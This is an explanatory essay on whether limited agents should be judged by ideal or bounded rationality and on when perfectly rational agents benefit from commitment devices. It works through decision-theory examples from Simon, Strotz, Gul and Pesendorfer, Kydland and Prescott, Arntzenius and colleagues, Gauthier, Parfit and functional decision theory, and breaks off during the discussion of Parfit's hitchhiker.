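# Should limited agents be judged by ideal rationality or by bounded rationality?

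## What do ideal and bounded rationality mean?

Philosophers and decision scientists use "rationality" to mean believing and choosing well given one's evidence and aims. The best-developed theories of rationality describe an agent (anything that forms beliefs and makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program) that never runs short of memory, time or computing power. Because actual agents constantly run short of these, philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists disagree about the right normative standard for them, which is the measure of whether a belief, choice or way of thinking is good or bad. Ideal rationality is the standard that an agent without such limits would meet. Bounded rationality is a standard that takes into account an agent's limits and the resources its thinking uses.

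Nobody in this dispute denies the limits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* collects some measurements. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the capacity of human short-term memory at about seven items, and later work suggests that it may be as low as four. Checking one's beliefs for consistency is hopeless on a grander scale. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that 140 logically independent beliefs already give about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases to check, enough to occupy a very fast supercomputer for 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes these cases as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The larger number is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark each of the 140 true or false.)

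### The ideal

To prefer one option to another is to consider it more desirable or more worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with two conditions on preferences. Completeness means the agent can rank any two options, possibly as equal. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it also ranks C at least as high as A.

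A ranking shows which options an agent prefers, but not by how much. Utility is a number that records both, and the usual way to measure it is with lotteries. Suppose a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff that makes a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff exactly as attractive to the traveller as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so the numbers cannot be used to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

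Beliefs get numbers too. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Expected utility puts the two kinds of number together. For an option A and the possible states of the world S₁ to Sₘ:

EU(A) = p(S₁) × u(A in S₁) + p(S₂) × u(A in S₂) + … + p(Sₘ) × u(A in Sₘ)

Here p is the agent's credence in a state and u is the utility of the outcome of A in that state. Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* works through the case of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that they think is 50% likely to be seaworthy.

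| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 | 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110 |
| Stay at home | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Expected utility theory recommends the boat. It would stop doing so if the credence in seaworthiness fell below 4/9, where the two options tie.

An agent can comply with the theory without doing this sum. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern added two more conditions to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that an agent who prefers B to A still prefers B when each is mixed with the same chance of some third thing. They proved that an agent ranks lotteries as if by expected utility if and only if its preferences among them meet all four conditions. So the ideal constrains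 the pattern of an agent's preferences but not how the agent arrives at them. Philosophers call preferences that fit this pattern coherent. Separate arguments, many of which appeal to sure losses, aim to show that incoherence is a fault.

Credences must also be coherent, which means they must obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the rules for a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Credences in the possibilities may not be negative and must add up to 1, and the credence in any claim must equal the total for the possibilities in which the claim holds. When new evidence arrives, the agent must set its credence to 0 in every possibility the evidence rules out and scale the rest up in proportion until they add up to 1. Say the would-be sailor gives 0.5 to a sound hull, 0.3 to a leaking one and 0.2 to a rotten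 one, and a surveyor then rules out rot. The credence in a sound hull should rise to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and the expected utility of the boat rises with it, from 110 to 132.5. The agent must update this way on all the evidence it receives and revise every belief the evidence affects.

Under these rules, an agent must have credence 1 in every logical truth, however long and obscure the proof, because a logical truth holds in every possibility. If one claim follows from another, the agent can never be less confident of the consequence than of the premise. An agent that fully complies is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows everything that follows logically from what it believes. Defenders of these rules call themselves Bayesians, and some of them soften the demand by letting an agent have no credence at all in some claims, though any credence it does have in a logical truth must still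 be 1.

The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, found this awkward. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he imagines a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Mathematics already determines the digit, so the person must compute it to comply fully with the theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected, but could not show, that the attempt would end in paradox.

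### Simon's alternative

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had already proposed an alternative in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He wanted to replace the classical chooser of economic theory with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have in the environments where they live. The classical chooser must attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes, and know either what will follow from each option or how probable each result is. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or can, when a choice is at all complex.

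Simon's favourite illustration was chess. Every position is won, drawn or lost, and a player with unlimited computing power could find out which by following each line of play to its end. Simon took two middle-game positions and estimated that eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. He then searched roughly as chess players seem to, by picking a move that looked as if it led to a clearly won position, examining the opponent's replies, and switching to another move if some reply spoiled it. This left fewer than 100 lines to examine in each position. Two positions analysed by Simon himself are thin evidence, but later studies of expert players, which he reviewed in the 1970s, also found that they seldom considered as many as 100 branches before a move. This way of searching is a heuristic, a simple procedure that uses only part of the available information or draws only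 some of the possible inferences.

Satisficing was Simon's general term for stopping at "good enough". The agent has a threshold, which Simon called the aspiration level, and takes the first option that reaches it. In his example, the owner of a house considers $15,000 acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the owner has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The owner accepts an offer of $16,000, although a buyer with $25,000 might have come along a week later. A rational owner would prefer $25,000, but that doesn't count against satisficing, because the owner never gets to choose between the two offers. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when none appears, so even a stubborn seller eventually sells.

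One can still optimize the threshold, and Simon showed how in an appendix. The lowest price the owner accepts each day should equal the price they can expect by waiting and continuing to choose well. Suppose three days remain, and each will bring a single offer of $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, all equally likely. On the last day, the owner must take the offer, which is worth $15,000 on average. On the second day, the owner should therefore refuse anything below $15,000, so the expected price on reaching that day is (18,000 + 15,000 + 15,000) / 3, or $16,000. On the first day, the owner should refuse anything below $16,000.

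This calculation needs the probabilities of all future offers, which real sellers do not have. Simon's seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities. So the limits that prevent an agent from finding the best choice can also prevent it from finding the best shortcut. Later attempts to define exactly the best that a limited agent can do, such as bounded optimality and resource rationality, may face the same problem.

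### Description, advice and standard

Simon thought his definitions might help both to describe people and to judge them, and writers have since used "bounded rationality" for theories of both kinds and for theories that give advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses arithmetic to distinguish the three. A descriptive theory covers how children and adults actually add. A prescriptive theory gives advice on how to teach them, and it will recommend different lessons for a child and an adult. The normative standard for both is Peano's axioms, a short set of principles that define the natural numbers. The axioms determine which answers are right, even though they don't describe how a child thinks and would be a poor first lesson for a six-year-old.

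Thoma notes that expected utility theory might be a good standard for choice but bad advice, if most people are poor at working out expected utilities and do better with simple heuristics.

This answers two quick arguments against the ideal. People's failure to maximise expected utility doesn't show that it is the wrong standard, just as their mistakes in addition don't show that Peano's axioms are wrong. If people would do worse by trying to maximise it, that affects what we should advise them to do, not the standard itself. For bounded rationality to compete with the ideal, its defenders must also claim that people's limits affect the standard. Still, the comparison with arithmetic may make the ideal look somewhat stronger than it is, because everyone agrees on the answer to a sum, while according to the encyclopedia it remains an open question whether the standards of human rationality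 can be put into axioms at all.

### What the standard applies to

A standard of rationality must also specify what it judges. Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) distinguishes judging a choice from judging the process behind it. For example, when a shopper looks for the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements, the prices and contents of the foods determine one right answer. A diet is substantively rational if it matches that answer, regardless of how the shopper chose it. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

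Ideal and bounded rationality set different standards for problems like the travelling salesman's, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. One could in principle find it by trying every route, but as cities are added, there are soon too many routes for any computer to check. Simon saw no point in prescribing the best route when no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of computing. He argued that a theory of rationality for such problems should be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions.

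We can judge an agent's design as well as its choice and its procedure. In the 1955 paper, Simon distinguished how an organism should behave given its limits from how to increase its capabilities, and he hoped that his definitions might suggest directions for the design of computers. A cognitive architecture consists of the parts of a mind or machine that stay constant over time and across tasks. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of working memory, whose capacity is part of the architecture, while the beliefs it holds at a given moment are not.

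All three verdicts can differ in one case. Suppose a chess player searches sensibly, runs short of time and makes a losing move. The move was bad even though the search was good, and a player with a larger working memory might have seen the refutation.

Theorists disagree about how far a verdict on deliberation or inquiry should carry over to the behaviour or belief it produces. Simon judged the rationality of behaviour by the deliberation that produced it, and one could treat beliefs in the same way, so that a belief is rational if it came from rational inquiry. Thorstad works with the more cautious view that beliefs and procedures need separate verdicts. On this view, some apparent disagreements are not real. If a defender of ideal rationality calls a belief incoherent, and a defender of bounded rationality calls the inquiry that led to it flawless, both may be right.

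### Two forms of the dispute

Whether a real disagreement remains depends on how much each side claims. Thorstad distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the dispute. In the weak form, ideal and bounded rationality are compatible kinds of assessment, and defenders of bounded rationality claim only that an account of rationality is incomplete without it. In the strong form, there is only one kind of rationality, and its standards take the agent's limits into account. Thorstad leans towards the strong form but leaves the weak one open.

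Suppose Savage's bettor declines to compute the digit of π and gives each of the ten candidates a credence of 0.1. By the ideal standard, all ten credences are wrong, since one should be 1 and the others 0. By a bounded standard, she has done well if computing the digit would cost more than the prize. In the weak form of the dispute, both verdicts are correct, and the question is which one matters for a given purpose. In the strong form, defenders of the bounded standard hold that her credences are not irrational in any sense that deserves the name, while defenders of the ideal can hold that she is irrational but has an excellent excuse.

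The strong form is attractive for two reasons. First, the ideal adapts very little to the agent. In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds*, Thorstad observes that coherence requirements are the same for toddlers, teenagers and toads, whose minds have very little in common. Second, there is an analogy with bodily action. Nobody has a duty to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, and nobody posits a second sense of rational action, free of the body's limits, in which failing to lift it would count against a person. Thorstad sees no better reason to posit such a sense for thinking.

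The analogy has force, but it does not settle the matter, because people judge physical performance both with and without allowance for ability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, making a different point, mentions young children who cannot run a mile in under four minutes and are also not excellent runners. The second judgment makes no allowance for the size of their legs. The strong form therefore needs a reason to think that "irrational" works like "failed to do what she ought", which allows for what she could do, and not like "not an excellent runner", which does not.

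## When would an agent that reasons perfectly want to bind itself?

A commitment device is an arrangement by which an agent removes or penalises its own later options, such as handing over the car keys before a party or putting savings in an account that charges for early withdrawals. In one kind of case, standard decision theory supports the natural view that such devices are only for people who fall short of ideal rationality, and that a truly rational agent could keep the keys and simply not drive. It contradicts that view in several other kinds of case, which makes the view a good test of what the ideal includes.

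### Why extra options should do no harm

Suppose an agent will make a choice tomorrow and can decide today which options to leave open. Economists call the set of open options a menu. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) say that a standard decision-maker judges a menu by its best option. Every option on a shortened menu was also on the original, so the best one left can't be better than the original best. Removing options therefore can't help such an agent, and may leave it worse off.

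Uncertainty strengthens the argument against binding. Suppose an agent will choose on Saturday between a concert, worth 6, and a hike, worth 10 in dry weather and 0 in rain. Today it thinks rain is 50% likely, and by Saturday morning it will know. Committing now to the concert is worth 6, and committing to the hike is worth 5. If it waits, it can hike when it is dry and go to the concert when it is wet, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Waiting is worth 2 more than the better commitment, so the agent would give up as much as 2 to keep both options open.

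This argument is hard to fault for a lone agent with stable preferences and a handful of choices to make. But it assumes that whoever picks from the options wants the same things as whoever set them, and that changing the options changes nothing else.

### Preferences that change with the date

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him up so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The economist Robert Strotz used Ulysses's instructions to the crew as the epigraph of *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), a paper on spending. Strotz concluded that a person who makes the best possible plan for the coming years generally won't stick to it, even if nothing unexpected happens.

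For example, an agent might halve the value of any reward that is not immediate, and have to choose between a reward worth 6 on Tuesday and one worth 10 on Wednesday.

| | Value of 6 on Tuesday | Value of 10 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Asked on Monday | 3 | 5 |
| Asked on Tuesday | 6 | 5 |

On Monday the agent prefers to wait for the 10, but on Tuesday it takes the 6. Preferences that reverse merely because time passes are time-inconsistent, and economists call this pattern present bias. On Monday the agent would pay 1 for a device that forces it to wait, since buying the device is worth 5 − 1 = 4 and leaving itself free is worth only 3.

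Impatience alone does not cause the reversal. An agent that halves the value of a reward for each day of delay is at least as impatient, but it values the two rewards at 3 and 2.5 on Monday and at 6 and 5 on Tuesday, so it prefers the reward of 6 on both days. Strotz proved that only an agent that discounts this way, by the same proportion for every equal stretch of time, is sure to keep to its plan when it reconsiders.

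Strotz described two ways a person can deal with the conflict. One is to precommit, as Strotz did by taking his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, even though he could have used the interest he gave up. The other is "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan that one will actually follow. Suppose the agent in the example could also take 4 on Monday and give up both later rewards. If it expects to wait for the 10, which it values at 5 on Monday, it turns down the 4. On Tuesday it takes the 6 instead, which it valued at only 3 on Monday. If it plans consistently, it takes the 4. By its Monday values, this is better than ending up with the 6 but worse than binding itself to wait for the 10.

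*Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) sets out the philosopher Jon Elster's exact account of what Ulysses does. An agent binds itself if it acts now in a way that removes some of its later options without adding any, and if acting now is easier than making the right choice later without help. Verbeek moves the story to a modern suburb, where Ulysses is walking home from the office past a bar called the Sirens, and his friends will call to him from the door. If he will still want to go home when they call, he doesn't need to bind himself. But he might expect to go in against his own better judgment, which philosophers call weakness of will and usually treat as a lapse in rationality. Or he might expect his preferences to change, so that when he reaches the door he will prefer a beer to dinner. On the orthodox theory, going in would then be rational, so Ulysses has to protect himself against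 his own future rationality. Elster recommends taking another way home in both cases.

The agent with present bias is like the Ulysses whose preferences change. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in such a person, so long as they take the coming conflict into account. The conditions of expected utility theory apply to preferences at one time, so the agent can meet them on Monday and again on Tuesday. Someone could exploit the agent with a pair of swaps, but only if it doesn't see the second one coming. Suppose it has the right to the 6. On Monday it will pay 1 to swap this for the 10, and on Tuesday it will pay another 0.5 to swap back, so it ends up with what it started with and is 1.5 poorer. An agent that foresees the second swap will refuse the first unless it can make it irreversible, in which case it gets the 10.

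It also matters why the preferences change. Verbeek imagines an 11-year-old boy who finds girls revolting but has noticed that older boys feel differently. He would be foolish to bind himself to a life of chastity, since what is good for him will change as he grows up. In the example, what is good for the agent doesn't change between Monday and Tuesday, because the rewards are the same, only nearer. That is a reason to side with the Monday agent, but not a decisive one. Strotz compared a person over time to a crowd of different individuals, and thought it hard to say which of them should be sovereign. In practice, he trusted people's judgment when all the dates they were considering were some way off.

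However we judge its preferences, the agent reasons flawlessly and still wants the device, which is enough to refute the simple form of the claim.

Such agents will not necessarily bind themselves often. In *Why don’t present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson counts as commitment only a pure restriction of one's options, with no tax break or other benefit attached, and observes that people rarely buy one. His model has an agent that multiplies the value of everything not immediate by 0.7, a typical estimate for people. It must do a one-hour chore that will cost it between $0 and $40 of its time, depending on the day, and each day of delay costs $5. If a binding deadline makes the agent do the chore on the first day, the average cost is $20. Without a deadline, the agent waits for a day when the chore costs less than about $15, and the average total, including delays, is about $16.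 An agent with no present bias would get that total down to $15. Procrastination therefore adds only about $1, while the deadline would add another $4. The agent knows this, so it declines the deadline and puts the chore off. A deadline starts to save money when delay costs about $11 a day, but it never saves more than about $2, so a $5 fee for setting it up would wipe out the gain.

### Temptation without a change of mind

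Gul and Pesendorfer wanted to explain why people avoid temptation without supposing that their preferences change. Their example is a person who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, and she knows that at noon she will crave the hamburger. Each dish has two numbers: u measures how good it would be if nothing else were available, and v measures how tempting it is. The value of a menu is then

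U(menu) = the highest u + v on the menu − the highest v on the menu

Let the vegetarian dish have u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger u = 4 and v = 3.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hamburger only | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 3 | 7 |

When both dishes are on the menu, she orders the vegetarian one, but resisting the hamburger lowers her utility by 3. She would therefore pay up to 3 to eat at a vegetarian restaurant, even though she would order the same dish there. If the hamburger's v rose to 8, she would order the hamburger, and the menu with both dishes would be worth only 4 to her.

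The agent's preferences among menus are complete and transitive, and they satisfy versions of continuity and independence. Gul and Pesendorfer drop only the rule that a menu is as good as its best item. They instead require that a combination of two menus rank no higher than the better one and no lower than the worse. This excludes some real forms of temptation. For example, ten desserts may be harder to resist than one, so two menus together could be worse than either alone. They accept this restriction to stay close to the standard theory.

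A defender of the options argument can say that the larger menu doesn't contain the smaller one's best item, because the vegetarian restaurant offers lunch without the effort of resisting a hamburger. This description is fair, and it saves the argument formally. But if adding an option changes all the others, the argument can never show that an addition to a real menu is harmless. Even an ideal agent can have cravings, because expected utility theory doesn't dictate what an agent finds unpleasant, and the effort of resisting a craving can be unpleasant in the same way as a headache.

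When temptation is too strong to resist, Gul and Pesendorfer's agent behaves just like Strotz's, so choices alone may not reveal which description is right. But the two descriptions differ on whether binding is a clear gain. Strotz's Monday agent benefits at the expense of the Tuesday agent, who wanted the 6. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has no later self with a rival view, so removing the hamburger simply makes her better off. She may still fail to remove it. Noor (2005), in *Commitment and Self-Control*, points out that a smoker can be tempted today by the prospect of being able to smoke tomorrow, so giving up that freedom itself takes self-control.

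### Other people

The economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but is afraid the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner promises to keep quiet, but both know he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free, so the kidnapper does not release him. Schelling suggested that the prisoner might confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then let him go, because the prisoner will have a reason to stay silent.

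The prisoner's preferences are stable. He would most like to go free and talk, next to go free and stay silent, and least of all to remain a captive. He isn't tempted or confused. But the kidnapper knows that the prisoner, once free, would be able to talk and would choose to.

Threats work the same way. Suppose a firm threatens to sue over a $100 debt when suing would cost it $300. A debtor who expects the firm to act sensibly will ignore the threat. If the firm first deposits $500 that it will forfeit unless it sues everyone who doesn't pay, suing becomes cheaper than not suing. The debtor then pays and the firm gets its deposit back, so the firm has gained $100 by making one of its own options worse.

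A government can do better by binding itself when its citizens anticipate its choices. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. Once houses are there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. Citizens can work this out, so they build, and the government pays for the protection. It would have done better to outlaw building there. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, it is most efficient to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

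Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose normal unemployment is 5%, each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, and the harm to society is the unemployment rate plus one eighth of the square of the inflation rate. The table gives the total harm.

| | Government chooses 0% inflation | Government chooses 2% inflation |
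|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | 5 | 4.5 |
| People expect 2% | 6 | 5.5 |

Whatever people expect, the government does less harm by choosing 2% than 0%. People know this and expect 2%, so the harm is 5.5. A government that could bind itself to 0% would reduce the harm to 5. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness does not cause the problem, since the policymaker takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result holds even in a society of identical households, so it does not require conflicting interests.

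In all these cases, the options argument is wrong because it compares menus while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. Others may respond to the larger menu in ways that stop the agent from getting the best thing on it.

### Satan's apple

One could still defend the claim for an agent that is alone, has stable preferences and feels no temptation. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents a case against even this limited claim. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may take any number, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She likes apple but likes the Garden far more.

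Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns numerical values to the outcomes. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, while expulsion is worth −10. Satan offers the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered every piece within two minutes. If Eve takes the first ten pieces and stops, she ends up with 1023/1024. If she takes every piece, she gets the whole apple but is expelled from the Garden, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9.

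Eve does better by taking each piece, whatever she does with the others. If she is going to take only finitely many of the others, one more cannot get her expelled, and she gains by taking it. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway, so she might as well have this piece too.

If Eve decides all at once which pieces to take, she can resist this reasoning. If there were finitely many combinations, one of them would have to be best, and it would include every piece that is worth taking whatever else she takes. But an infinite set of combinations need not have a best one, and this set doesn't, since taking a million pieces is better than taking ten, and taking a million and one is better still. Eve should take some large finite number of pieces, and it doesn't much matter which number she picks.

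When she decides piece by piece, what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself. If she can, she binds herself to taking the first million pieces and no more. The binding has to be perfect, since with even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each later piece, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. If she cannot bind herself, and believes that taking or refusing a piece has no influence on what she will do about the rest, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every one. Resolving to stop at a million does not help, because when the next piece comes she will be free to reconsider, and taking it will be better than refusing it.

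To make this easier to accept, they imagine an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece solely in Eve's interests. The adviser for piece 37 cannot affect what the others do, so the best advice is to take it, and the same is true for every other piece. Eve is then expelled from the Garden, although no adviser has made a mistake. They conclude that agents like Eve suffer because they cannot bind themselves, and that this inability is not a defect of rationality.

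Meacham thinks this excuses the theory too easily. He draws from their paper what he calls the Binding Principle: if a theory of choice has a bad result only for agents that cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. He objects that telling Eve she would have been fine with a binding device is just telling her she would have been fine in some other situation. It would also be good to be omniscient, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to agents who aren't.

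Meacham undercuts this defence by showing that a rule can save an unbound Eve. Under his "cohesive" rule, an agent acts now on the complete strategy that looked best given its initial credences and utilities. In effect, the agent does what it would have bound itself to do. Eve may then stop at a million pieces without a binding device.

The disagreement is over what a theory of rationality should assess. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that an agent whose every choice is rational is beyond reproach, since choices are all it ever makes. Meacham counts it against a theory if an agent can knowingly follow it into disaster when another rule would have kept the agent safe. Both positions have drawbacks. The first implies that a perfectly rational agent can foresee its own ruin and still bring it about. Under the second, Eve may turn down the next piece even though she judges at that moment that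 taking it would not leave her worse off. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later paper on such cases, adds that these agents can be led into a sure loss even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

The apple case shows that a commitment device can be useful even to an agent who has stable preferences, acts alone and reasons perfectly. It gives nobody a practical reason to use one, because nobody will ever have to make infinitely many choices in two minutes. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, which discusses a puzzle about a choice that someone has already predicted, the philosopher Schwarz has some sympathy for the stronger claim that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves.

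### What the claim assumes

Under standard decision theory, an agent does not need commitment devices if its preferences between dated outcomes stay the same as the dates approach, if the options it turns down do it no harm, if nobody else acts on what it will be free to do, and if its series of choices has a last one. For example, if Eve were offered only a thousand pieces of apple and would be expelled only for taking them all, she would refuse the last piece and avoid expulsion. Under rival theories such as resolute choice and functional decision theory, an agent can have reason to keep to a plan it would not choose afresh, so fewer assumptions may be needed.

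The agent must also expect to choose as well later as it would now. Meacham mentions someone who has seen a coin land heads and knows she will forget the result before she can bet. She would gladly bind herself now to betting on heads. An agent with unlimited memory never has this problem, so ideal rationality guarantees this last condition, though not the others.

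## Could the right theory of choice make commitment devices unnecessary?

Strotz's Monday agent wants a commitment device because it will choose afresh on Tuesday, when the smaller reward will look better. Several philosophers think choosing afresh is the mistake. On their theories, a rational agent can adopt a plan and carry it out without outside help, so only agents that fall short of rationality need commitment devices.

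### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means carrying out an earlier plan because one adopted it, even when one would choose differently if deciding afresh. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, explains his argument with the example of an agent who wants to watch one episode of a television series during a coffee break and then get back to work. After one episode she will want another, and after two she will wish she had stopped at one.

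| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | One episode | None | Two episodes |
| After the first episode | Two episodes | One episode | None |
| After the break | One episode | None | Two episodes |

If she follows Strotz's consistent planning, she watches none because she foresees that one episode would lead to two. Yet she prefers one episode to none at all three times. A resolute agent watches one and stops. McClennen thought resolution had an advantage in cases like this, where the agent prefers the result of resolution to that of consistent planning at every stage.

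Elster held that preferring one thing to another just is choosing it when offered both. On this view nobody can act against their preferences, so Ulysses has to take a way home that avoids the bar. Verbeek rejects this view of preference. If a preference is a judgment that one option is better, Ulysses can judge at the door that the bar is better and still go home because he decided to, though he can also fail to. The philosopher Scott Shapiro had argued that a genuine decision makes the rejected option unavailable, but Verbeek objects that deciding would then be a perfect cure for weakness of will.

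In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou considers someone who wants a comfortable retirement but would rather leave the saving to her future selves. One small deposit makes almost no difference, so on any given day she prefers to spend the money, and she never saves. She could try to lock her money up, but a suitable device may be hard to find, and a procrastinator can put off setting it up. If resoluteness can be rational, she can simply resolve to save and then do it. Andreou suggests that devices might then "only be needed to compensate for irrational irresoluteness".

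### Which preferences set the standard?

Thoma doubts that the usual arguments show resoluteness to be rational. They appeal to what best serves the agent's own preferences, but her preferences change during the coffee break. Stopping after one episode is the best strategy by the preferences she has before the break, but watching two is best by those she has after the first episode.

The philosopher David Gauthier noted that an agent who is tempted today may still want to stop at one episode tomorrow, so by her present preferences, stopping every day is better than giving in every day. But Thoma replies that, by those same preferences, giving in only today is better still.

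McClennen's argument treats the stages of a person's life as partners who all gain by cooperating. Thoma finds no workable version of this argument. If the stages are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the plan. If they are one agent, she has changed her mind, and people don't usually have to honour a deal with a partner who no longer wants it. A farmer who has promised to help with a neighbour's harvest has no reason to insist on helping once the neighbour would rather work alone.

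Thoma suggests that the tempted agent's preferences may misrepresent what she wants. If she has cared most about finishing her work all along, she should stop after one episode, and no special theory of resolve is needed to explain why. If her underlying desires have changed, the original difficulty returns. Resolve has a separate role only if her desires don't settle which of the two rankings is right. She can then stick to one ranking and so avoid watching nothing, which is worse than watching one episode on both rankings.

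This is a good reason to doubt that commitment devices only make up for irresoluteness. If Strotz's Tuesday agent has truly changed its mind, taking the smaller reward shows no lack of resolve, and the Monday agent still has a reason to stop it. More resolve wouldn't help Gul and Pesendorfer's diner either, because she already resists the hamburger and pays for commitment only to avoid the effort of resisting.

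### Dispositions, bombs and coconuts

Thoma's objection doesn't apply when the agent's preferences stay the same and the difficulty comes from other people. Gauthier worked on cases like David Hume's example of two farmers who would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. One farmer's crop ripens first, and once he has had his neighbour's help, he would be better off not returning it. The neighbour can foresee this, so each harvests alone.

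Gauthier assumed that people can often tell how others are disposed to act. If so, someone who is disposed to keep promises can enter agreements that others are shut out of, and will do better overall. He concluded that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for the agent to have, even when the act itself makes the agent worse off. On this view, the farmer should keep his promise, and he doesn't need a contract to make him do it.

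Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, agrees that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition but denies that it must be rational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other turns himself into someone who ignores threats, since this is the only way to stay free. Then the first man has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for the second man to refuse and die.

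Gauthier accepted this at first. He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit then adds to the example that the disposition once saved the man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has been good for him on the whole, so even the revised view implies that he should die rather than hand over the coconut. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be good for the agent when he acts. The man could then hand over the coconut, but the farmer could also break his promise once his own crop was harvested, unless he was negotiating another agreement at the time.

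Parfit also uses a case from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Taking it is rational, because the robber sees him do it and realises that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them does nothing to persuade the robber, but on Gauthier's view it is rational because it results from a state that is good for the man to be in. Parfit finds that very hard to believe, and most readers will agree.

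Gauthier also argued that people do better if they accept his view. Parfit answered that a useful belief can be false. For example, a demon might reward people for believing that rational agents must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie.

The two philosophers agree about which disposition to acquire but disagree about whether the later act is rational. If Parfit is right, a rational agent will sometimes need a device that makes it act irrationally, such as the drug.

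### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, try to show that the later act is rational after all. Their main example is a puzzle that also comes from Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city for 1,000, which the agent can pay only on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment, but she predicts with 99% accuracy whether the agent will pay. The agent values its life at 1,000,000.

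| | Driver predicts correctly (99%) | Driver is wrong (1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent disposed to pay | Rescued, pays: 999,000 | Left in the desert: 0 | 989,010 |
| Agent disposed to refuse | Left in the desert: 0 | Rescued, keeps the fare: 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Once in the city, an agent that chooses afresh compares 999,000 with 1,000,000 and refuses to pay. The driver usually predicts this and leaves the agent to die. A device that forced the agent to pay would therefore be worth 979,010 to it. If the driver is equally reliable about agents who would pay and agents who wouldn't, her accuracy only has to exceed 50.025% for the disposition to pay to be better.

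Both standard theories recommend refusing to pay. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about, and paying in the city can't bring about a rescue that has already happened. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the news of it would be, and an agent who already knows it is safe would learn from paying only that it is 1,000 poorer.

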